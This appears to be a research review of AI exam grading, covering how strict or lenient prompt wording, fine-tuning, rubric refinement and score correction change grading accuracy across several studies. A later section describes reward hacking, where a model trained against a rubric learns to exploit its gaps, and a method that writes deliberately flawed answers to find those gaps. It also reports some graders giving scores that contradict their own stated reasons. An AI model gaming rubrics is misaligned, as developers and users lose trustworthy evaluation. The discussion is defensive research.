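Calling the model "harsh" added less than 2 points of error, far less than telling it to withhold credit. The ban on partial credit alone stopped Mistral and Llama from grading at all, while the demand for the minimum score did more harm to Qwen. Mistral's error was 25.05 when the prompt kept both of these instructions but called the assistant "fair", and 4.23 when the prompt kept the ordinary preamble and only changed "strict" to "harsh".

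Two other preambles called for rigorous or exacting grading but did not include an instruction to withhold credit. Thirteen of the open-weight models received all three preambles. The harsh one pushed 11 of them past the 8-point line, while each of the other two pushed only 2 past it.

The ban on partial credit also depended on whether each task's code ran correctly, which the models couldn't check. Nobody ran the code for them, and the prompt left out the output from the students' own runs, so they had to guess. A grader that guessed "no" whenever it was unsure would give many zeros while still following its instructions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Mistral gave every student 0 on the first question, including at least one whose work both markers had given full marks.

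### Three patterns of failure

An average error doesn't reveal how a grader fails. With the harsh preamble, Gemma-3-27B had an error of 11.55 points without giving anyone 0 on the first question. GLM-4-32B had a smaller error, 9.66, but gave 273 students a 0 there. Habibullah and colleagues therefore checked how many of the students with 0 on the first question still earned something on the second. They sorted 19 models, the 17 open-weight ones and two from Google's Gemini family, into three groups:

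- **Whole submissions at zero:** five models gave 0 on the first question to most or all students, and few of those students earned anything on the second.
- **Single questions at zero:** five models gave many students 0 on the first question but graded the second. Qwen3-Coder-30B did this to 357 students, of whom 274 earned points on the second question.
- **Lower marks throughout:** nine models rarely gave 0 and mostly just marked down. Both Gemini models were in this group.

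Some of the models that gave zeros on single questions also wrote reasons that contradicted the score. On the first question, both markers gave one student 12 out of 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote that the student had completed most tasks correctly and listed partial credit that added up to 10 points, but gave a score of 0. The researchers read the reasons for all the zeros that two Qwen models gave on this question. The reasons listed credit for 86 of 437 zeros from one model and 152 of 357 from the other.

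A program that adds up the listed points, as in the checklist for the trigonometry question, would catch these contradictions but wouldn't fix the grading. The listed credit averaged less than 3 points out of 12, and most of the zeros had no listed credit beside them.

The contradictory reasons suggest that the score followed the ban on partial credit while the explanation followed the rubric. If so, removing the point-by-point breakdown should ease the conflict and make the scores more accurate. Habibullah and colleagues tried this with five models on the computer vision exam, and the error rose in all five, by up to 6.4 points. On the machine learning exam, it rose clearly for two and barely changed for three. The breakdown may have protected students by leading the model to credit parts of a task separately. However, the rubric stayed in the prompt, so the test reduced the conflict without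 removing it. The cause remains unclear, and a conflict between score and explanation wouldn't account for the models that gave everything a zero.

### Splitting the rubric did not undo the instruction

Grading each rubric item in its own call, so that a small, concrete item leaves less room for a sweeping judgment, substantially helped only one of the four models tested. Habibullah and colleagues tried this on the first 100 students with models that had failed, keeping the harsh preamble in each call. Mistral's error fell only from 27.3 to 26.3 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 21.2 to 20.0, while Llama still gave everyone 0. GLM-4-32B's error fell from 8.9 to 5.0, but that was still more than its 2.2 with the ordinary prompt.

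A checklist may not lead to partial credit if a general instruction forbids it, because the model can apply that instruction to every item and still give a total score near zero.

Another remedy was to grade each question once with the harsh prompt and once with the ordinary one, then have a third call settle the differences using the rubric. This brought all four models back to roughly the accuracy they had with the ordinary prompt, but it took three calls per question. Deleting the harsh sentences would have achieved much the same without the extra calls.

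### Why the same words helped on the other exam

On the machine learning exam, the harsh preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse at grading and seven better. The table shows average errors for four of these 17 models and for two leading closed models, which only their developers can run. On the second exam, the markers disagreed by an average of 5.13 points.

| Model | Computer vision, ordinary | Computer vision, harsh | Machine learning, ordinary | Machine learning, harsh |
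|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.52 | 13.52 | 4.70 | 10.17 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |

The models that improved had been giving too many marks. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-Coder-30B over-marked the machine learning exam by an average of 10.4 points. The harsh preamble lowered its marks by 12.0 points, leaving them slightly too low. The preamble also lowered its marks on the computer vision exam by 12.2 points, but the model had already been under-marking that exam by 2.7. Across the 16 models that kept grading the second exam, the more a model over-marked at first, the more the harsh preamble tended to help (a correlation of −0.73).

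So the preamble offset one error with another without improving these models' judgment of what deserves credit. A teacher who saw only the second exam's results might adopt the preamble and then badly misgrade the next exam.

Worked examples were a safer way to correct Qwen3-Coder-30B than the harsh preamble. Two graded examples per question lowered its error from 11.12 to 5.84 on the machine learning exam, almost as much as the preamble did. On the computer vision exam, the examples lowered its error from 4.50 to 3.34, whereas the preamble more than tripled it. The example scores came from the best AI grader for each exam, so part of the benefit may come from copying a stronger model.

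### Smaller shifts in the leading closed models

None of the closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic collapsed under the harsh preamble, meaning that their errors stayed below three times the markers' disagreement. But that threshold still allows large errors. GPT-5.5 under-marked the computer vision exam by 1.65 points out of 35 with the ordinary prompt and by 4.25 with the harsh one. The harsh prompt would therefore have taken another 2.6 points from the average student, easily enough to change a grade. Claude Opus 5's error rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

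A lenient preamble could do as much harm by making grades too generous. It lowered GPT-5.4's error from 4.69 to 2.69 on the computer vision exam, where the model had been too severe, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the machine learning exam. Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, over-marked the machine learning exam by an average of 17.8 points with the lenient preamble.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be partly due to age, since most of the open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025, while most of the closed ones are newer. Newer open-weight models may handle a harsh preamble better, but a school should test that before relying on it.

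### A liberal reading of a mathematics rubric

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of applying one rubric. Six configurations of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude graded answers from about 28 students to seven discrete mathematics questions. The strict version required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal version allowed partial credit for a valid idea with imperfect notation or presentation, but didn't let the model assume reasoning the student hadn't written down.

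The liberal version brought all six configurations closer to the human scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 18.39 to 13.75. However, Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal version after seeing that the strict one graded this exam too harshly. The comparison therefore shows that leniency corrected harsh grading here, but it gives little evidence about which version would suit another exam.

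Even the models' better totals were inaccurate. The published error measures imply that the highest and lowest human totals were only about 30 points apart. If the human totals were roughly normally distributed, giving every student the average mark would have produced an error of about 6 points, which is lower than any model's error.

Better average scores also don't guarantee a better ranking of students. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 with the liberal version. With 28 students, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.78, so the drop could be due to chance. It's still worth checking the ranking as well as the average error, because a lenient rule can raise the scores of weak answers to the level of better ones.

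### Training the model instead of rewording the prompt

The main alternative to better wording is to train the model on graded answers. Habibullah and colleagues did this with five small open-weight models using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They pooled about 3,900 graded answers to single questions from both exams, used the average of the two markers' scores as the target, and held out a fifth of the students for testing.

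On the computer vision exam, the five models' average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 points, while the markers differed from each other by 2.83 points on the same students. On the machine learning exam, it fell from 7.95 to 3.41, while the markers differed by 5.19. When the researchers compared the models with each marker separately, the trained models agreed with the markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam. In the tenth, the difference was too small to tell which agreement was closer.

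Training also removed nearly all of the models' sensitivity to harsh wording. Before training, the harsh preamble raised Llama-3.1-8B's error on the computer vision exam from 7.99 to 25.28. Afterwards, its error was 2.01 with the ordinary preamble and 1.96 with the harsh one. Across all five models, none of the three demanding preambles raised the error by more than 0.32 points. Lenient wording still raised one model's error on the machine learning exam from 3.45 to 5.26.

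These gains are larger than any from rewording with the same models, but they require far more graded answers. The training answers came from 1,286 students, and two people graded each student's answers. Refining a rubric with GradeOpt or CARO took about 180 graded answers per question. A course with thousands of graded answers from an exam has usually finished marking it, so training mostly helps with later exams, which may have new questions.

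The researchers also tested models on an exam they hadn't been trained on. Models trained only on the machine learning exam had an average error of 3.57 on the computer vision exam, well below the untrained models' 5.54 but above the markers' disagreement of 2.83. Models trained only on the computer vision exam had an average error of 5.36 on the machine learning exam, close to the markers' disagreement of 5.19. Some grading skill carries over, but a new exam would still benefit from its own graded answers.

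Insensitivity to instructions could also be a drawback. If a teacher changes how many points a rubric item is worth, the model has to apply the new value instead of the standard it learned. The tests with different preambles don't show whether the trained models would do this.

Smaller samples may be enough for some tasks. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites a model that reached a QWK of 0.70 on the TOEFL11 English test essays after training on 480 essays. Harada and colleagues refined a rubric for the same collection, and their best average QWK was 0.64. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose.

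### Correcting the scores afterwards

If an AI grader is simply too harsh or too generous, a program can measure its average error on a graded sample and subtract it. Models differ in severity even with identical prompts. Rangel and Davalos gave 18 open-weight models the same rubric for school essays scored from 1 to 6, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high. Telling them all to be strict would correct some of these models and make others worse.

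*LLM Judges as Raters* measures the effect of subtracting the average difference between AI and human scores. On Brazilian essays scored out of 1,000, this reduced the typical error of 12 models from 191 points to 167 when the difference was estimated from ten human-graded essays, and to 160 with 100. One of the most severe models failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were above a pass mark of 600. Subtracting the average difference cut this to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

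A general instruction to be strict or lenient can't fix scores that bunch in the middle, and neither can subtracting points from every score. The models that Rangel and Davalos tested gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85%. Kimi K2.6 bunched its scores too, even though its average was almost exactly right. Telling it to be lenient might help the best essays, but it would also raise the scores of weak essays that already score too high.

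With 100 graded essays, a program can instead learn where each score should begin. In Rangel and Davalos' tests, this lowered the best single model's QWK from 0.575 to 0.538. Combining the three best models with essay length gave 0.758, about as good as agreement between people. But length alone gave 0.688, so much of that result may come from copying the markers' preference for long essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the scores have serious consequences.

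### Turning severity into rules for named cases

The ban on partial credit was already limited to a specific case, code that doesn't run. It was a bad rule because the model couldn't tell whether the code ran, and because it removed credit for the whole task when the rubric gave points for each part. A useful rule about severity depends on something the grader can see in the answer and affects only the relevant points. This matters most when a rubric is vague about score boundaries, because the rubric then does little to limit the effect of a general instruction to be strict.

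CARO's rules for the mathematics teachers' answers, such as the one against vague mentions of understanding, are strict in this way. Under another rule from Chu and colleagues, an answer that only describes a procedure gets 1 instead of 2. With these rules, an AI grader doesn't have to decide how strict to be in general, and it has no reason to mark down a specific, well-supported answer.

For the computer vision exam, a teacher could replace "be strict" with a rule such as "If the student has not frozen the pretrained part of the network, give 0 for that item and grade the other items as usual." Lenient rules can be just as specific. In the reasons it gave, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often penalised valid solutions whose variable names or order of layers differed from the reference solution. A rule not to deduct marks for these differences would address that error without prompting the model to raise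 every mark.

None of these studies compares a general instruction to be strict with specific rules that are equally strict, so this advice is an inference. It is based on the harm done by the two sentences that told the grader to withhold credit, and on CARO's success with rules for particular errors.

The rules still need testing on answers that markers have already graded before they affect students' marks. A teacher can run the AI grader on the same sample with and without each new rule, then compare the average difference from the markers' scores, the number of zeros, and the results for weak, middling and strong answers. A collapse like Mistral's would be obvious after a handful of answers, but a shift of two or three points would take a larger sample to detect. The sample should come from the exam that the model will grade, because the same preamble halved Qwen3-Coder-30B's error on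 one exam and more than tripled it on the other.

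## Do the gains from refinement last?

People usually refine a rubric using one set of answers, one group of markers and one AI grader. A high score at the end may mean that the rubric now states the standard the markers had in mind. It may also mean that the rubric suits those answers, those markers' habits or that model's quirks, in which case the gain will shrink when one of them changes. Part of the gain may disappear even on other answers from the same class, because the chosen version scored best partly by luck.

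### How much of a win is luck

Suppose ten rubrics would each match the markers on 70% of essays in the long run. Testing each one on 100 essays will give results that scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The highest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above 70%, so the top-scoring rubric will appear to be about 77% accurate, although it is no better than the other nine.

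This assumes that each rubric gets its own 100 essays. In practice all ten grade the same essays, and an unusually easy batch raises every score without helping any rubric win. Luck then depends on $d$, the share of essays on which one of two rubrics matches the markers and the other doesn't. With $k$ rubrics and $n$ essays, the winner's accuracy is too high by about

$$e_k \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

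where $e_k$ is the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws, 2.04 for thirty). If any two of the rubrics differ in this way on a fifth of the essays, the winner looks 4.9 points too good instead of 7. If they are close variants that differ on only a tenth, it looks 3.4 points too good.

The table uses $d = 0.2$ and a true accuracy of 70%. The last column is the 95% margin of error for a single rubric that nobody selected.

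| Graded answers | Best of ten looks too good by | Margin of error for one rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.7 points | ±18 points |
| 50 | 6.9 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | ±9 points |
| 250 | 3.1 points | ±6 points |
| 600 | 2.0 points | ±4 points |

Harada and colleagues' experiments used up to ten new rubrics and 100 validation essays per run, about the same as in this example. On its questions for teachers, GradeOpt chose among more candidates with only about 25 validation answers per question, so its validation scores could easily have been ten points too high.

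Choosing the best version is still worthwhile when the rubrics differ in true accuracy. If the standard deviation of that accuracy is 3 points, the rubric that scores highest of ten on the same 100 essays will look 6.7 points more accurate than the average rubric but will actually be about 3.2 points more accurate.

A separate test set removes the overstatement, because luck on the validation essays doesn't carry over to new ones. But it doesn't improve the choice of rubric, and the test score has its own margin of error. The test set also stops being separate if someone revises the rubric after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same answers. The test answers are usually written by the same students and scored by the same markers as the rest, so testing on them can't show that other markers would disagree, as the Thai bar examiners did.

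Luck doesn't explain all of the gains. Wang and colleagues repeated their refinement on three questions with three different divisions of the answers, and on average the refined rubrics did better than the starting ones every time. On question 9, average QWK for the three starting instructions ranged from 0.09 to 0.32 before refinement and from 0.58 to 0.61 afterwards. However, when they ran the same refinement on question 1 three times, one run lowered QWK slightly, from 0.742 to 0.728. A teacher who refines a rubric once needs a test set to tell whether that run helped.

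### Fresh answers for every round

*RubricWorld* proposes a stricter safeguard for repeated refinement. Its optimiser tests each edit on answers that no earlier round has used. The edit must correct at least 80% of the wrong decisions at the score boundary it targets, and spoil no more than 8% of the correct decisions at each boundary the researchers chose to protect. The confidence bounds on these rates must also meet the limits. At 95% confidence for each bound, even a perfect edit would have to be tested on at least 14 wrong decisions and 36 correct ones to pass.

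The paper compared this rule with one that used only the observed rates, with gpt-5-mini grading a collection of essays scored from 1 to 6. Refinement spoiled 3.2% of correct decisions under the stricter rule and 7.8% under the simpler one, while QWK was almost the same (0.451 and 0.460). But the limits the paper describes are hard to reconcile with another of its results. The edits that the optimiser chose corrected only 16% of the targeted errors on average, so few could have met an 80% requirement.

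Fresh answers also run out quickly. The researchers reserved 1,500 essays for these checks, or 300 per round if split equally across five rounds. Fewer than 1% of essays in this collection have the top score of 6, so each round would include two or three of them, far too few to test a rule about what earns that score.

### When 90% accuracy is worse than no grading

Even a fair test score can mislead if nearly all the answers deserve the same mark. On one physics item, Chu and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.90 with CARO but a kappa of −0.02. In the GradeOpt paper, Chu and colleagues report that 243 of 252 students failed what appears to be the same item, so failing every student would be 96% accurate.

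Kappa exposes this problem, but it is also unreliable here. A test set for this item has about 50 answers, of which perhaps only one or two are passes. Suppose there is one pass, and the AI grader misses it and wrongly passes four other students. Accuracy is 0.90 and kappa is −0.03. If the grader also passes the right student, accuracy rises only to 0.92, but kappa rises to 0.31, so a single answer determines whether the grader looks useless or mediocre. At the item's pass rate, a test set would need about 560 answers to include 20 passes.

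To tell whether refinement worked, a teacher should look at how many answers have each score and how many of those the AI grader got right.

### The same questions, answered by new teachers

Chu and colleagues tested whether GradeOpt's rules still worked on other people's answers. They collected 1,352 answers to the first of their questions for mathematics teachers and 1,364 to the second, all from new teachers across the United States. They set aside 100 answers to each question for further refinement and tested on the rest. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

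| Question and answers | Original rubric | Refined rubric | Refined again on 100 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first sample | 0.76 | 0.88 | – |
| 1, new teachers | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2, first sample | 0.56 | 0.85 | – |
| 2, new teachers | 0.59 | 0.70 | – |

The refined rubrics still beat the originals, but by much less. The gain on question 1 shrank from 0.12 to 0.03, and on question 2 from 0.29 to 0.11.

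Agreement seems to have fallen for different reasons on the two questions. On question 1, the original rubric also did much worse with the new teachers, so their answers were probably harder to grade or marked to a different standard. (Chu and colleagues don't say who marked them.) On question 2, the original rubric did about as well as before, and only the refined one did worse. Some of its rules may have fitted the first sample too closely, but the 0.85 may also have been partly luck, since the first test set had only about 53 answers.

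GradeOpt has a check meant to warn of such problems before anyone marks the new answers. It averages the log probability the model assigns to its chosen scores and compares this with the average on the training answers, −0.20. Question 1 averaged −0.22 and failed the check, while question 2 averaged −0.16 and passed. If these are natural logarithms, the model's typical confidence was 80% on question 1 and 85% on question 2, against a threshold of 82%.

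Chu and colleagues conclude that the check is valid, but two questions are very little evidence, and question 2 passed the check even though the refined rubric had lost more than half its advantage. A model can also be confident and wrong. Marking some of the new answers by hand is slower, but it measures the problem directly.

The second refinement on question 1 used only 100 new answers and raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78 on more than 1,200 others, far more than chance would explain. It's less clear that the old rules helped, because Chu and colleagues didn't try refining the original rubric on the same 100 answers. If that had also given a kappa of 0.64, the first refinement would have contributed nothing for the new teachers.

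### Rules that move to new questions

Advice on how to write a rubric might carry over from a question about the angle of the sun to one about vinegar, even though rules about the content would not. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying the rubric-writing rules learned on each of the ten ASAP-SAS questions to the other nine, which gives 90 transfers for each of their three starting instructions.

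Depending on the starting instruction, 62% to 76% of the transfers gave a better rubric than the unrefined instruction did, and QWK improved by a median of 11% to 18%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules include generally useful advice, such as how to handle vague phrasing or when to merge overlapping elements.

But that improvement is measured against a weak baseline. The unrefined instructions produced rubrics that did worse on average than no rubric at all, with a QWK of 0.42 to 0.45 against 0.49. An improvement of 11% to 18% would bring a typical rubric to roughly 0.5, about the same as the model's score without one. So it's doubtful whether borrowed rules are worth using on a new question.

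Few transfers matched refinement on the new question itself: 3% did with the one-sentence instruction, 16% with the paragraph and 27% with the five-step procedure. Wang and colleagues think a detailed procedure leaves room only for small adjustments, which are easier to reuse. This may be right, but direct refinement also achieved less with the five-step procedure (an average QWK of 0.57, against 0.62 for the single sentence), so the transferred rules had a lower score to match.

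For now, each new question needs its own graded answers. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the rules learned on many questions and keeping those that recur. These might transfer better than rules learned on one question.

### Moving a rubric to another model

Schools will often want to change models, and a company may replace its model even if schools want to keep it. GradeOpt and CARO don't address whether the gains from refinement last after such a change, because their main tests use the same grader for refinement and final scoring.

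How well a refinement method works depends heavily on the grader. The next table shows accuracy on the essays scored from 1 to 6 in *RubricWorld*. Each method refined the rubric separately for each model. APO is the general prompt optimiser that GradeOpt builds on.

| AI grader | Original rubric | APO | RubricWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 15.5% | 34.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
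| gpt-5-mini | 18.2% | 24.1% | 46.7% |

RubricWorld's gains on the essays look very large, but with Llama its refined rubric was still less accurate than giving every essay a 3, which would have matched the markers on 36.7% of the test essays. With QwQ, the refined rubric was barely more accurate than that. No method was best for every model. On the private short-answer questions, GradeOpt was the most accurate with gpt-5-mini, APO with QwQ, and RubricWorld with Llama.

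*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether a finished rubric works with a different AI grader. The researchers had a model write checklists for judging chatbots' answers and then repair them, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They then gave the unchanged checklists to five other AI graders and tested whether the better of two answers got the higher score.

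With GPT-4.1-mini, the repairs raised accuracy on one set of hard comparisons from 62.1% to 73.6%, a gain of 11.5 points. With the other five graders, the gain was between 6.7 and 8.1 points. On two other collections, about 90% and 60% of the original gain carried over on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the repairs improved the rubrics themselves and didn't just fit one grader. The results support most of that claim, but the smaller gains with the other graders suggest that some of the improvement was specific to GPT-4.1-mini.

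A rubric that contains the facts may be easier to transfer to a different grader. When Lin gave six AI graders full rubrics with official answers, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, while the answer being graded explained 95.6%. However, nobody had fitted those rubrics to a particular model, so they had no model-specific gains that switching graders could erase.

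Some refined rules should therefore transfer better between models than others. "Labels on containers earn no marks" records a decision by the markers, and any competent model can use it. A rule telling the grader to be wary of phrases like "some understanding" corrects one model's habit of over-marking. A stricter model may not have that habit, and the same rule could make it under-mark. This is an inference, since none of these studies tracks individual rules from one model to another. They also don't test a refined rubric on a later version of the same model.

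The safest approach is to keep the graded sample and rerun it whenever the model changes. A sample of 100 answers is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If one version is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the answers, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 3.2 points.

### How many graded answers are enough

Most of these studies used only one sample size, so they don't establish a minimum. The GradeOpt result with new teachers suggests that 100 answers can make a clear difference. Wang and colleagues used far more, typically 300 to 700 for refinement and another 200 to 270 for validation. In the GradeOpt paper, Chu and colleagues also found that agreement on one question rose when the system graded 64 answers per round instead of 20 or 32, but that finding is more relevant to batch size than to the total needed.

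The number of answers needed depends on what they are for. A few answers are enough to find a common misreading. If a problem affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. But a rule based on one example will probably fit that example too closely, and even 100 answers would contain only about five examples.

Choosing between versions takes more graded answers, as the calculation for ten rubrics shows, and measuring the final accuracy to within four points takes about 600. A teacher with 60 graded answers would do better to read the disagreements, write a few rulings and test two or three versions at most than to have a program compare dozens of rubrics.

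When few answers score near the top or bottom of the scale, a teacher can look for more of them to use in writing the rules. The teacher can then measure accuracy on a random sample, so that the result still describes the whole class.

### Answers written to satisfy the rubric

Students' answers mostly stay the same while someone refines a rubric, but a language model's answers change when developers use the rubric to train it. The model writes several answers to each request, an AI grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit any gap in the rubric to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

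Yang and colleagues give two examples of rubrics that miss errors. In the first, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full credit because the rubric covers only the name of the capital and has no item for its location. In the second, an answer describes the mathematical idea of convergence wrongly but passes because a rubric item is too loose. The item requires a definition without specifying what a correct one contains.

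Exam checklists can have the same gaps. In the trigonometry question, a student who had memorised the solutions could write them under meaningless algebra, pass the checks for both cases and the complete solution set, and get 4 out of 8.

The paper's method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts. A model tries to write an answer that passes every item but seriously fails the task. A second model call, which doesn't see the rubric, judges whether the alleged flaw is real and serious. If it is, a third call rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer finds that the other valid items are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

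The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of comparisons. The best rival method reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one step reached 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On one of the benchmarks, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 items to 4.7, so most of the benefit came from improving the items rather than adding more.

The model has to write actual answers with deliberate flaws. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible flaws, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. A teacher could use the same idea by asking a model for a wrong answer that earns full marks, then checking by hand whether it is really wrong.

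Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with the repaired rubrics. On 13 of 15 measures, these models scored higher than models trained on rubrics from four other methods. However, eight of these leads were less than one point and the results have no margins of error, so the advantage in training is less certain than the improvement in the rubrics. The models trained with repaired rubrics also did best on average on health questions with criteria written by doctors, which is a good sign because training never used those criteria.

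### One expert answer is a sample of one

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried to find what a rubric lacked by comparing a model's answer with an expert's. An AI grader listed the flaws in the model's answer, and another AI call turned these into new rubric items. The new items tended to treat the expert's particular details and choices as requirements, so a different but equally good answer risked losing points. Tkachenko and colleagues present this as a failed approach and give no figures for the damage.

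Basing a rubric on one expert's answer is an extreme case of fitting it to a small sample. Lin's results show that an official answer can be essential when a question has one correct answer, but when there are several good answers, you can't tell from one expert's version which features matter. In the health collection that Tkachenko and colleagues used, the experts' answers didn't even score highly on the experts' own rubrics.

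The final method, Rubricon, instead compares several answers from a strong model with several from a weak one. It writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one whose items the strong model passes more often than the weak one does. It next adds items for missing requirements, partly by writing bad answers and looking for flaws the rubric doesn't cover, much as RubricArmor does. It then removes items that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, and items that an evasive or weak answer could easily satisfy.

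To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used them to rank eight models' answers to each task and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average rank correlation on four collections was 0.428, which is better than the 0.393 of the best alternative but still only modest agreement with the experts. The rubrics were also almost twice as long as the experts', averaging 32 items rather than 17.

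Some of the eight models were newer than GPT-5.1, which wrote the rubrics. This makes the test more relevant to rubrics meant for long-term use, although the results don't separate newer models from older ones. Tkachenko and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the rubrics will keep working as models improve.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.739 on unseen health questions, judged by criteria that doctors had written. When trained with the best alternative's rubrics, it scored 0.708. The lead of 0.031 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043) persisted when two other AI graders scored the same answers.

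Removing easy items carries a risk that these tests may miss. One task is about helping a friend who has eaten peanuts and whose throat is swelling. Rubricon removed an item that forbade advice likely to increase the danger, such as telling the friend to run, because evasive answers could pass it too easily. That makes sense for ranking the eight models' answers, since an item that they all pass can't separate them. But if a model trained against the rubric later started to give such advice, the item that penalised it would be gone. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, and a doctor would have good reason to put this item back.
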